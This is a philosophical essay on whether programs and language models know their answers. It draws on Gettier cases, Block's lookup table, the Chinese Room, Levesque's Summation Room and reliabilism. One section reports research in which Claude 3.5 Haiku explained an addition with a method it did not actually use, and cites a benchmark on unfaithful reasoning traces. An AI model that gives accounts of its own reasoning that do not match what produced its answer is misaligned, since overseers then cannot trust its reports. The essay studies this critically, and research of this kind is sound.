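# Whether a computer program knows what it outputs, and what reasoning traces show about it

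## What is being asked when a program is said to know

People often say that a computer program that answers correctly knows the answer. Knowing here means knowing that a statement is true, as opposed to knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Philosophers have long disagreed about what such knowledge requires of a person, and it is unclear how much of any account applies to a machine. The question has drawn wider interest with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. They produce correct answers, as well as paragraphs that read like someone working out a problem.

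Three programs are each asked "Is 1591 prime?" The lookup program finds 1591 in a long list of numbers marked "yes" or "no" and prints "no". The testing program runs a primality test, finds that 1591 lacks an arithmetical property that every prime has, and prints "no" without factoring it. The factoring program prints "no, it is 37 times 43". All three are right, but it is not obvious which of them knows that 1591 is not prime.

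One way to decide is to go by the answers. On this view, each program knows if it is right about 1591 and the other numbers put to it, however it works inside. Much research on language models takes this approach. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) cites an influential 2019 definition on which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The paper also notes a weakness in this definition, which is that a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" but a reworded version with "Hamburg".

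The other way is to judge by the process behind the answers. The lookup program only copies an entry, while the factoring program (if it does what its output suggests) works out the answer. But retrieving an answer doesn't rule out knowing it. A person who reads "no" in a reliable printed table of primes would ordinarily count as knowing that 1591 is not prime, and most of what anyone knows about capitals and dates is recalled. So anyone who defends this view still has to say which processes count.

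A separate question is what trace a program leaves besides its answer. A decision procedure is a method that always halts with the correct yes or no for every question of a given kind. This definition restricts the outputs but not the steps. If the question is whether a number is prime, a lookup table, which stores each answer separately and retrieves it without computing it, satisfies the definition for the numbers on its list. A primality test that never errs satisfies it for every whole number, given enough time and memory. Could such a procedure, which returns only one word, also leave a trace that resembles a person's reasoning, and what would the resemblance prove? A program might know something without leaving such a trace, or print a convincing one without knowing anything, so answering the question about knowing does not answer the question about traces.

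### Truth, belief, justification and basing

The usual starting point is a three-part definition. In the form that the American philosopher Edmund Gettier attacked, as Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set it out, a subject S knows that P if and only if:

- P is true;
- S believes that P;
- S is justified in believing that P.

Philosophers call this the traditional analysis, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* notes that twentieth-century critics of the analysis were the first to put it in this form. Justification is whatever makes a true belief more than a lucky guess, and theories differ on what that is. In the encyclopedia's example, a man becomes convinced, for no reason, that a flipped coin will land tails. The coin does land tails, so his belief was true, but he did not know that it would.

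The three programs clearly meet the truth condition for knowledge, but it is less clear that they meet the belief condition. The philosophers Lipton and Sprevak (2006), answering a reader's question about whether machines can have knowledge, start from the premise that knowing something requires believing it, and that believing requires representing how the world might be. Whether computers represent anything is disputed. Rapaport (2014) avoids the dispute by stipulating that a computer believes a truth when its database contains a representation of it, and has justification when it deduced that truth from axioms it also stores. Under this stipulation, a computer that deduces can know. The lookup program believes that 1591 is not prime but has no justification, because it deduced nothing. Rapaport grants that the definition of knowledge he uses is flawed, and his stipulation will not persuade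 a reader who doubts that a database entry is a belief.

One can also doubt that knowing requires belief. The philosopher Colin Radford described a man who takes a history quiz, thinks he is guessing, and correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died. He gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that the man knows the date, because he once learned it, but does not believe it. Critics reply either that he tacitly believes it or that he does not know it. If Radford was right, lacking beliefs would not by itself prevent a program from knowing something.

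Gettier raised a different kind of objection, that a person can meet all three conditions and still lack knowledge. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of them. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it, because his evidence has nothing to do with what makes it true. Most philosophers agree that Smith lacks knowledge, but they have not agreed on what to add to the definition.

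Another ingredient of knowledge, basing, matters a great deal for programs. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone actually holds it, as opposed to one that merely exists. The encyclopedia's entry on knowledge gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it only because a black cat crosses the street. Her belief is true and she has good reasons available, but she holds it because of the cat. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, compare such cases to doing the right thing for the wrong reasons.

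According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common view is that a reason is the operative one if it causes the belief. In Kevin McCain's version, this means roughly that changing the reason would change the belief in a regular way. This test is easy to apply to programs. Suppose the lookup program's disk also holds a file with the proof that 37 times 43 is 1591, but the program never opens it. Deleting the file would not change the program's answer. Like Ingrid's evidence, the proof is an available reason, but the answer is not based on it.

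However, causing a belief is not quite enough to make something a reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but is no part of his reason for it. Philosophers disagree about how to exclude such causal chains. Language models raise the same difficulty, because a written step may influence an answer without supporting it.

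### Three things called a trace

An execution trace is a record of the steps a program actually took, at a stated level of detail. The lookup program's trace is short: go to entry 1591, read "no", print it. If the factoring program divides by each prime in turn, its trace has twelve divisions, from 2 up to 37, the first prime that leaves no remainder. A person with a pencil might write the same twelve lines. The testing program's trace is a series of multiplications and remainders in which neither 37 nor 43 need appear as a divisor, and few people would recognise it as anything they do. At a finer level of detail, with each processor instruction recorded, the twelve divisions would become a far longer list.

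A witness is a piece of data that lets someone else check an answer. The pair 37 and 43 is a witness that 1591 is not prime, because anyone can multiply the two numbers and get 1591. A proof is a longer way to make an answer checkable, deriving it in steps that a reader can verify. A witness does not show how the program found it, since a lookup table that stores each number's factors would print the same line as a program that computes them.

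A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Given everything written so far, the network computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its Claude models perform billions of computations for each word they write, most of which their developers cannot interpret. This loop produces the written steps in the same way as the final answer. Unlike an execution trace, the steps are not a log of the network's operations.

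Once written, the steps do become input, because the network uses them to compute the next token. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) stress that one pass through the network has a fixed depth, so a model that must take more steps for harder problems can take them by writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes to Levy and colleagues the view that a chain of thought is better regarded as part of the computation's stored state than as a message to a reader. Like scratch paper, it can be indispensable to a calculation and still be a poor account of how the calculation was done.

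*Beyond Semantics* (2025) compares execution traces with traces written by a model. It trains language models on records of the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, takes to find a path through a maze. The trained model then writes a trace in the same format, followed by a path. A separate program checks the written operations one by one for errors, including cases where the path the model prints differs from the path its written operations would give. This mismatch cannot happen in a correct run of A\*, because the path comes from the operations. According to *Beyond Semantics*, the same check is close to impossible for the long natural-language traces of large models, because the text allows several equally good readings.

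### Faithful and valid traces

A reasoning trace can be faithful or valid, and the two properties are easily confused. A trace is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer. It is valid if its steps, read as an argument, establish the answer, whether or not they produced it. Nwadike and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, and require each step of a valid trace to follow the rules of its field and the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. If Ingrid defended her belief by citing the crime figures she had ignored, her argument would be valid but unfaithful, because the figures are a good reason for her belief but not its actual basis.

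*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case like this in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 and gave 95. One path of computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method does establish 95, so the explanation is valid, but it does not describe the computation the researchers observed. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it was not a reasoning trace, and a model that wrote out the carrying first might well have used it. The researchers also caution that their method of tracing the computation captures only a fraction of it, even on short prompts.

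For the opposite combination, suppose a language model given the question about 1591 writes that the digits add up to 15, so 3 divides the number and it is not prime. The digits actually add up to 16, and 3 does not divide 1591. If the answer really came from that mistake, the trace is faithful but invalid, and the answer is still right. The model, much like Smith with his ten coins, has then drawn a true conclusion from something false.

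To tell whether a trace is faithful, Nwadike and colleagues suggest altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes, which is close to McCain's test for basing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful when the question influences the answer through the written steps, rather than through a shortcut that bypasses them. These tests are valuable because they establish that the answer depends on the text, but the definition requires a little more. As in Plantinga's spilled tea example, words can affect what follows for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

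Readers who judge traces directly can mistake invalid reasoning for unfaithful reporting. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled traces from four language models. Among the correct answers, 605 had traces labelled faithful and 185 had traces labelled unfaithful; among the wrong answers, the counts were 189 and 204. Whether an answer is correct therefore does not establish whether its trace is faithful. But the experts could not see inside the models and relied on signs in the text, and nearly 58% of the traces they marked unfaithful were classed as having gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Under the definitions above, many of those are failures of validity, and a trace with such flaws may still accurately report the model's muddled reasoning.

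### What might be the knower

In "the program knows", "the program" could mean the stored program, one run of it, or the program together with its tools and users. For the lookup program, the stored file is a natural candidate, since it contains the entry for 1591 before anybody asks. The factoring program's file need not contain the fact that 37 times 43 is 1591. A particular run computes that fact and holds it in memory, and it may be gone when the run ends. If a language model passes the question to a calculator and copies the reply, it is easier to say that the two together know the answer than that the model alone does. Louise Antony, in the same exchange as Lipton and Sprevak, gives a reason to include the users as well. She argued that symbols in the computers of the time had only the meaning that people assigned to them.

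Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user's conversation partner is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation thread, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware running it. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds that the search for the interlocutor's physical location fails, and thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. The choice of subject matters for knowledge because a fact that appears midway through one conversation may be available to that thread and to no other run of the same model.

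Whether any of these three programs is conscious is a separate question. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies terms such as "grounded" to language models literally, based on how their explanations match observable results, and makes no claim about inner experience. Rapaport mentions people who feel that knowing also requires being aware that one knows, and suggests that a computer might qualify if it stored a record of what it has stored. A system that feels nothing could keep such a record. But anyone who holds that knowledge requires belief, and that only a conscious being can have beliefs, must first settle whether a program is conscious before crediting it with knowledge.

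## Thought experiments about machines that answer correctly

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging a machine by its answers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, either a person or a program, and the program passes if judges do no better than chance at telling which it is. According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Turing meant passing to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. A good chess program, for example, might be intelligent but unable to hold a conversation. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said only that the questions of whether a machine could pass and whether it could think were "near enough for our present purposes", not that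 they were the same.

Most of the thought experiments that followed are about intelligence, understanding or consciousness, and few mention knowledge. They are still relevant to knowledge because they examine the same inference, from correct answers to a conclusion about whatever gives the answers. But a conclusion about intelligence doesn't automatically apply to knowledge, since it takes very little intelligence to learn something from a printed table.

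### Block's table

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that two systems could behave exactly alike, whatever anyone might say to them, even though only one of them was intelligent. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had briefly mentioned a similar machine in 1956, but Block was the first to work out the idea in detail. McCarthy and Claude Shannon concluded that a definition of thinking must include something about how a machine arrives at its responses.

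Suppose the test lasts an hour. People type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into that time. Programmers record every conversation in which the machine's side reads like an ordinary person. During the test, the machine only searches these records. When the judge types a sentence A, it finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

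This machine passes the test because the recordings cover anything the judge might type. But it only matches what the judge types to a recording and copies the reply. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. So the ability to give sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence. Block's alternative, psychologism, is the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it.

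McDermott points out that the table must store delays as well as words, because a person takes longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The table works only if the test has a fixed time limit and the judges can't compare their conversations. He estimates that if a judge may type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common English words, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at every turn. For fifty exchanges he puts the whole table at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, although his own figures multiply out to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, and a table of either size would not fit into the observable universe.

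Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott cites, think it matters a great deal that Block's lookup table could never exist. They read Turing as claiming only that any machine that actually passes the test thinks, and an impossible machine is no counterexample to that. Block was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. His argument can therefore be sound without giving anyone a reason to doubt the intelligence of a real program that passes.

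A lookup table for prime numbers could actually be built. A list that marks every whole number up to ten billion as prime or not prime, with one bit for each, takes up 1.25 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A program that used this list would answer correctly about all those numbers. Almost everyone agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but it is much less clear that a program lacks knowledge because it looks its answers up.

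### Where the table's answers came from

If the machine has no intelligence, something else must explain why its replies make sense. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses this point in relation to consciousness. He calculates that a table of all conversations of twenty remarks, each of ten words from an 850-word vocabulary, would have 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. Only a minute fraction of the ways to fill in such a table would sound human, so one that sounds human needs an explanation. The obvious one is that somebody simulated a human brain, ran the simulation on every possible input and stored the results. Yudkowsky argues that such a table resembles a mobile phone, which can talk about philosophy only because a person is at the other end of the line.

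He then considers someone who insists that the table came about by pure chance. He says such a table would not be conscious, because consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs. Two tables could therefore have identical entries even if only one had a conscious mind behind it.

Block had anticipated the comparison with a telephone. He agreed that his machine, like a two-way radio, is a conduit for other people's intelligence, but noted that the people who wrote its replies never hear the judge's questions. McDermott doubts that this difference matters much, and describes a series of cases to show why. In the first, an actor answers the judge live, which is plainly cheating. In the next, a crowd of actors prepares a reply to every possible message, and the judge receives the one that fits. Then the actors work two messages ahead, then three, until they have written the whole table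 before the judge sits down. McDermott finds no point in the series at which the judge stops talking to the actors.

The question of origin also applies to knowledge. If the lookup program's list of primes is accurate because somebody tested each number, its "no" for 1591 is more than a lucky guess. If someone had filled in the list by tossing coins and happened to get every entry right, the program would print the same answers, but a person who relied on it would be right only by luck. Whether justification requires more than a reliable origin is a question for theories of knowledge. But the origin of an answer doesn't settle who knows it. When a mathematician says over the phone that 1591 is not prime, the listener comes to know this and the phone does not. Even with a complete history of the lookup program's list, we could not tell whether the program is like the listener or like the phone.

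In his main reply to Block, McDermott builds the table in a different way. He starts with a program that models a person's mind well enough to converse for an hour. He insists on leaving open the possibility of such a model, since otherwise no program would ever pass the test and there would be nothing to argue about. Given a limited range of inputs, the program can pass through only finitely many states in an hour, so a mechanical procedure could convert it into Block's table, a branching diagram with a node for each state and a branch for each possible message. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the original program, and argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original. He thinks people find the table stupid because they look only at the small search routine and ignore the vast structure it searches.

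Suppose we run the factoring program on every number up to a million, store each "yes" or "no", and discard the divisions. The resulting table gives the same verdicts as the program, but it doesn't divide by 37 when someone asks about 1591. If processing at the time of the answer is what matters, the conversion has removed it, and one might resist McDermott's argument on that ground. He assumes that a conversion that preserves every reply also preserves the mind, which Block denies. McDermott's argument still makes it harder to dismiss the table as obviously unintelligent, which is most of what he set out to do. A human parallel supports him in the case of knowledge. Someone who once worked out that 1591 is 37 times 43, and years later remembers only that it isn't prime, would ordinarily still count as knowing that it isn't.

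### The Chinese Room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the most famous argument against inferring understanding from good answers. He imagines himself in a room with a large rulebook. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, which he can't read, and the book tells him which characters to write in response. The people outside can't tell his replies from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that producing the right symbols by following rules, which is all a computer does when it runs a program, is not enough for understanding.

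Unlike Block, Searle doesn't say how the book works. It might be a giant table or contain any procedure that a computer could carry out. An objection to the size of Block's table therefore doesn't by itself count against Searle's argument.

The usual response in computer science is the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one component of the room and that the whole system, made up of Searle and the book, understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the book and throws it away. He is then the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

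The computer scientist Hector Levesque argues in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) that whether someone could memorise Searle's rulebook without learning Chinese depends on what the book contains. If it were a thorough Chinese–English manual, with instructions to translate each message into English, think of a reply, and translate the reply back, anyone who memorised it would have learned Chinese. Levesque admits that this example is no help to artificial intelligence, because it relies on the reader already understanding English. But it shows that Searle needs a book that a person could memorise and use perfectly without learning the language. Levesque claims that no such book could exist. Since nobody knows what a rulebook for Chinese conversation would contain, he argues for this using an easier task.

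### The Summation Room

In a thought experiment by Levesque, a person who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to send back the sum of each list. Levesque describes several books that might let the person do this.

Book A is a pure table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on, until they reach the entry where the sum is written. They are looking up sums, not adding, and this would still be true if they had memorised the book. Book A is therefore the kind of book Searle's argument needs. But each of the twenty numbers can take 10¹⁰ values, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, and the more usual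 estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰, so the book cannot be made. Storing only some of the sums would not help, because a device with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque took to be about the limit of what anyone could build, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer to a randomly chosen list.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten grid with the sum of every pair of single digits, and four short procedures:

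- The first procedure looks up two digits in the grid.
- The second uses the first to add one digit to a three-digit number.
- The third uses the second to work down a column of twenty digits, keeping a running total.
- The fourth applies the third to each column from right to left. If the rightmost column comes to 093, the person writes down 3 and starts the next column from 009.

This is more or less what schoolchildren learn. Levesque claims that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they never connect the procedure with arithmetic.

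Levesque also considers whether a book in between could be small enough to exist but still only a trick. His example, Book C, comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries and is just about possible. The person goes down the list, using the device to add each number to a running total and dealing with the leading digits separately. Levesque points out that this, despite all the looking up, is ordinary column addition in base ten billion, with a larger grid to memorise. He argues that any book too small to store the answers has to break the numbers into parts, combine the parts, and assemble a result. If it does this without outside help, and works for any list of numbers or can easily be adapted to do so, he counts it as addition, however odd it looks. Similarly, nobody denies that the method Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962 is multiplication,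 although it is nothing like the school method and is much faster on long numbers.

That last step depends on a generous use of the word "addition", as Levesque acknowledges. Strictly, someone with Book B knows only how to add lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque says we credit them with knowing how to add in general as a "courtesy", because the book would need perhaps one more page to cover every list. We would not extend this courtesy to someone who had only memorised the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers.

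### From adding to knowing

Levesque's argument is convincing about what the book must do, but its implications for knowledge are less clear because he groups several "mental qualities", such as understanding and knowing how to speak a language, and says he doesn't need to distinguish them. The distinction matters when the question is about knowing that something is true.

Levesque says that the person with Book B might never have heard of addition, and that the book could use unfamiliar symbols in place of digits. This person can add but doesn't realise it. They seem not to know that the numbers on the list add up to the figure they have just written down, since they may have no beliefs about sums. If Book A could exist, someone who used it, had good reason to trust it and knew that its entries were sums would ordinarily count as knowing the sum of the list, despite doing no adding. Carrying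 out the addition therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing the result.

Levesque's person with Book B is much like Searle's description of himself in the room, as someone who produces the right symbols without any idea what they are about. Levesque says the person knows how to add. Searle could agree and still say that the person doesn't understand the marks on the page.

This limits the argument's final step, from sums back to Chinese. Levesque reasons that a long, unrestricted conversation is far more complex than a sum, so if nobody can fake the sum, it is absurd to think a book could fake the conversation. That shifts the burden of proof onto Searle, as Levesque intends. But Book B meets an agreed standard for adding, and there is no agreed standard for understanding Chinese. Searle can accept that the rulebook must contain very elaborate procedures, far beyond any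 table, and still deny that carrying them out is understanding.

The argument from size also depends on the task. The prime table shows that looking up answers is practical for numbers up to ten digits, so a correct answer about 1591 is no evidence that a program computed anything. For numbers of two hundred digits, a complete table is as impossible as Book A, and a program that is always right must be doing something other than looking up answers. In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), Levesque returned to the problem of "cheap tricks" and proposed that artificial intelligence should study what behaviour depends on and how a system can achieve it, rather than settle for a good imitation.

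### Whether the size of a program matters

Levesque, like several other writers, contrasts a compact program with an enormous table. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson considers what would follow if that contrast mattered philosophically. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and inefficient if they grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

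Aaronson describes a common reply to Searle, that the Chinese Room misleads people into picturing something like a giant lookup table. To explain how a compact, efficient program could hold the same conversations, we would have to suppose that it contained representations of concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson observes that if this reply is right, a compact program might be sentient because it is compact, while a table that gave exactly the same answers was not.

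Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but says he is reluctant to take a position on it. He concludes, more narrowly, that anyone who thinks no computer could pass the test must argue that the program would need too much time or memory, and that nobody currently has the mathematics to prove this. His reasoning is that people judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, for which he allows a generous 10²⁰ bits. A table of every conversation up to that length is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to pass. Elsewhere in the essay, he suggests that knowing often amounts to having an efficient method for a whole family of questions.

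The claim that compactness matters could mean that a program's size is evidence of what goes on inside it. A program too small to store its answers must be computing them, and one can tell this without understanding how. This seems right, and it is the part of the reply that Levesque's room supports. The claim could also mean that compactness itself makes a program sentient or makes it know things, which is hard to believe. If someone bound Book B together with a billion blank pages, the person using it would still be adding, and a table with three entries is tiny but still only a table. Dowe and Hajek, whom McDermott cites, proposed adding a limit on program size to the Turing test, which makes sense if size is evidence.

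### Choi's definition of knowing

The blank pages suggest looking at how a program's size grows and not at how large it is. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds a definition of knowing on this idea. For a system S, he defines intelligence density as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

C(S) is the length of the system's complete description, including its program and stored data, but not the scratch paper it uses while running. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one doesn't shorten the description of the other. Choi makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

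On his definition, a system knows a domain if its number of independent outputs grows without limit as the domain grows, while the length of its description stays fixed. Its intelligence density then also grows without limit. A system whose description grows along with its number of outputs is only memorising. Padding a program with blank pages does not change the result, because the padded program still has a fixed length.

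Choi calculates the density of a version of Block's table that stores one response for each possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ such conversations, and each response takes about 1,300 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of responses, about 1,300, by the table's size gives a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Longer conversations lower it further. The density of the school method of multiplication instead rises without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi estimates that the method's rules and ten-by-ten table take up about 800 bits. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the density is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers.

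Choi's most surprising result concerns the n-bit adder, an electronic circuit that correctly adds any two binary numbers of n digits. Doubling its width takes roughly twice as many components, so C grows in proportion to n. There are 2²ⁿ possible pairs of inputs, whose logarithm is 2n, so the numerator also grows in proportion to n. The density therefore stays constant as the circuit gets wider. Choi concludes that the adder computes sums without knowing addition, whereas a program that applies one carrying rule to as many digits as it receives does know addition, even though the two give identical answers for every pair of numbers that fits the circuit.

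Levesque would probably be more lenient. He credits the person with Book B because somebody could easily extend the book, and somebody could just as easily extend an adder by repeating its pattern of components. Choi counts only what the system covers as it stands, which makes his definition stricter and easier to apply. Under his definition, the adding circuit in an ordinary processor doesn't know addition, but a short program that reuses the circuit to add longer numbers does.

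The definition is a poor guide to knowledge in the ordinary sense for two reasons. The first is that it does not require correct outputs. Choi states that a system can have unlimited intelligence density and still produce wrong outputs, and treats correctness as a separate matter that depends on the domain. A program whose sums were always one too high would satisfy the formula as well as a correct program would. Adding a condition that the answers be correct would easily fix this, and Choi's informal descriptions of knowing already include that condition.

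The other feature is harder to repair. The definition applies to domains that can grow without limit, and much of what people know isn't like that. There are about two hundred national capitals, and no short rule generates them from the names of the countries. Someone who has learned them all has memorised them, and so would not know them on Choi's definition. He allows a system to store frequently used results to save time, as people do with multiplication tables, but only if it could work them out again from a rule. His definition seems to describe mastery of a general skill more than knowledge of a single fact, such as that 1591 is composite.

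### Programs that answer only yes or no

Choi doesn't discuss decision procedures by name, and his definition has a gap when applied to them. The testing program correctly decides whether any whole number is prime and prints one word. It seems to be a clear case of knowing, because its description has a fixed length and it covers an unlimited domain. But it has only two possible outputs, so N is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the density stays at 1/C however large the numbers become. Taken literally, the definition implies that neither the testing program nor any other program that answers only yes or no knows which numbers are prime. The factoring program also prints factors, so it has unlimited possible outputs. If someone changed it to print only the verdict, it would no longer know anything about primes under the definition, although it would still carry out every division.

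The examples in Choi's paper don't settle whether N counts inputs or outputs. For a single logic gate, which has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, he counts the outputs and sets N at 2. For the adder and for multiplication, he counts pairs of inputs. The choice matters little for the adder. Two n-bit numbers have 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 possible sums, so counting the sums would roughly halve the logarithm of N and leave the density constant. For a yes/no program, though, the choice decides whether the program qualifies as knowing. If we count inputs, the testing program's N is 10ⁿ for numbers of up to n digits, the density grows without limit, and the program qualifies. A program that prints "no" whatever number it receives would then qualify too.

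Choi's requirement that outputs be independent is supposed to exclude cases like that last one. By this requirement, he says, a river has only one output, because it responds to every slope by flowing downhill. But the requirement is of no use for one-word answers, because Kolmogorov complexity is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and for a string as short as "no" that constant outweighs everything else.

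Choi's central argument contains a related mistake. He claims that a system knows a domain exactly when it repeatedly applies some rule of fixed size. He reasons that a fixed rule can't compress a typical long input, so long inputs must lead to outputs that contain a comparable amount of information. This is true of multiplication when one factor is given, but false of any decision procedure, which reduces a thousand-digit number to one word. The testing program repeatedly applies a fixed rule, so it knows by this criterion but not by the formula. A footnote suggests Choi would prefer to say that it knows. There he mentions a result of Shannon's about Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit, and concludes that most of them "are not knowable", which would be an odd remark if he thought none were.

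The sensible fix is to drop the number of outputs and keep the fixed rule. A program would then know a domain if it had a fixed length and correctly answered every question in that domain, whether in one word or many. The testing program would qualify and the lookup program would not, which fits what Choi says about adders and tables.

It is harder to test whether a program meets this standard when it answers only yes or no. Choi suggests choosing an input too large for any table to cover. If a program adds twenty ten-digit numbers correctly, luck is not a plausible explanation, because there are about two hundred billion possible sums. But a blind guess at a yes/no question is right half the time, and an informed guess can do much better. Only about 1 in 460 numbers of around two hundred digits is prime, so a program that always printed "no" when asked whether such a number is prime would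 be right more than 99.7% of the time. The judge would need to ask many questions and include plenty of primes. Choi also suggests examining the intermediate steps and checking that each follows from the one before by a short, regular rule. For that, the judge needs the program's execution trace, which a yes/no answer doesn't include.

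## What theories of knowledge require beyond a correct answer

A program that prints "no" whenever it is asked whether a number is prime is right about 1591, but hardly anyone would say that it knows 1591 isn't prime. Its answer is right only by luck, and philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires. Some require that a reliable process produced the belief, and others that the believer has a reason for it. To apply either idea to programs, we have to set aside doubts about whether they have beliefs and treat a printed answer as one.

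### Reliabilism

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the simplest form of reliabilism holds that S knows that P if and only if S believes P, P is true, and a reliable process formed S's belief. Frank Ramsey proposed something similar in 1931. Alvin Goldman developed the idea from 1979, mainly as a theory of justification. He noticed that perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. He counted a process as reliable if it produced a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. He didn't specify the ratio, because the ordinary idea of justification is also vague. It must be well above half, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008).

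On this view, the "no" for 1591 counts as knowledge only if whatever produced it also tends to be right about other numbers. The testing program and the factoring program pass easily. The program that always prints "no" should fail, but it passes if reliability is just the share of answers that are correct. Of the whole numbers up to 10,000, 1,229 are prime, so the program is right about 88% of the time, and it does even better on longer numbers.

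Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes two conditions on knowledge that look better suited to ruling out the program that always prints "no", but the program meets both trivially. Robert Nozick's condition, sensitivity, requires that if P had been false, S would not have come to believe it by the same method. Safety requires that P is true in all the closely similar situations where S comes to believe it by that method. A working thermometer that reads 98 degrees behaves as sensitivity requires, since it would have shown another figure at any other temperature, but one stuck at 98 does not. The program meets both conditions because 1591 could not have been prime, so "no" is the right answer about it in every possible situation. To rule the program out, we have to vary the question rather than the facts. Given 1597, which is prime, it would still print "no", whereas the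 testing and factoring programs would print "yes", and so would the lookup program if its list is correct.

The lookup program is a harder case, but Goldman's account of inference helps. He calls a process that takes beliefs as input conditionally reliable if it usually yields truths when it starts from truths. The new belief is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the input beliefs were justified. Copying an entry is as conditionally reliable as a process can be, so whether the output is justified depends on the entries, and therefore on how they got there.

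Reliabilism therefore makes a belief's justification depend on its history. Goldman's example is Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in a good newspaper a year ago and still believes in them, though she has forgotten where she learned about them. Her belief is justified because of how she acquired it. If she had acquired it from an untrustworthy paper, it would be unjustified, or much less justified, even if her present state of mind were the same. Similarly, if somebody filled a table by running the factoring program and discarding the divisions, the status of its answers would depend on how they were produced, even though the table no longer shows this.

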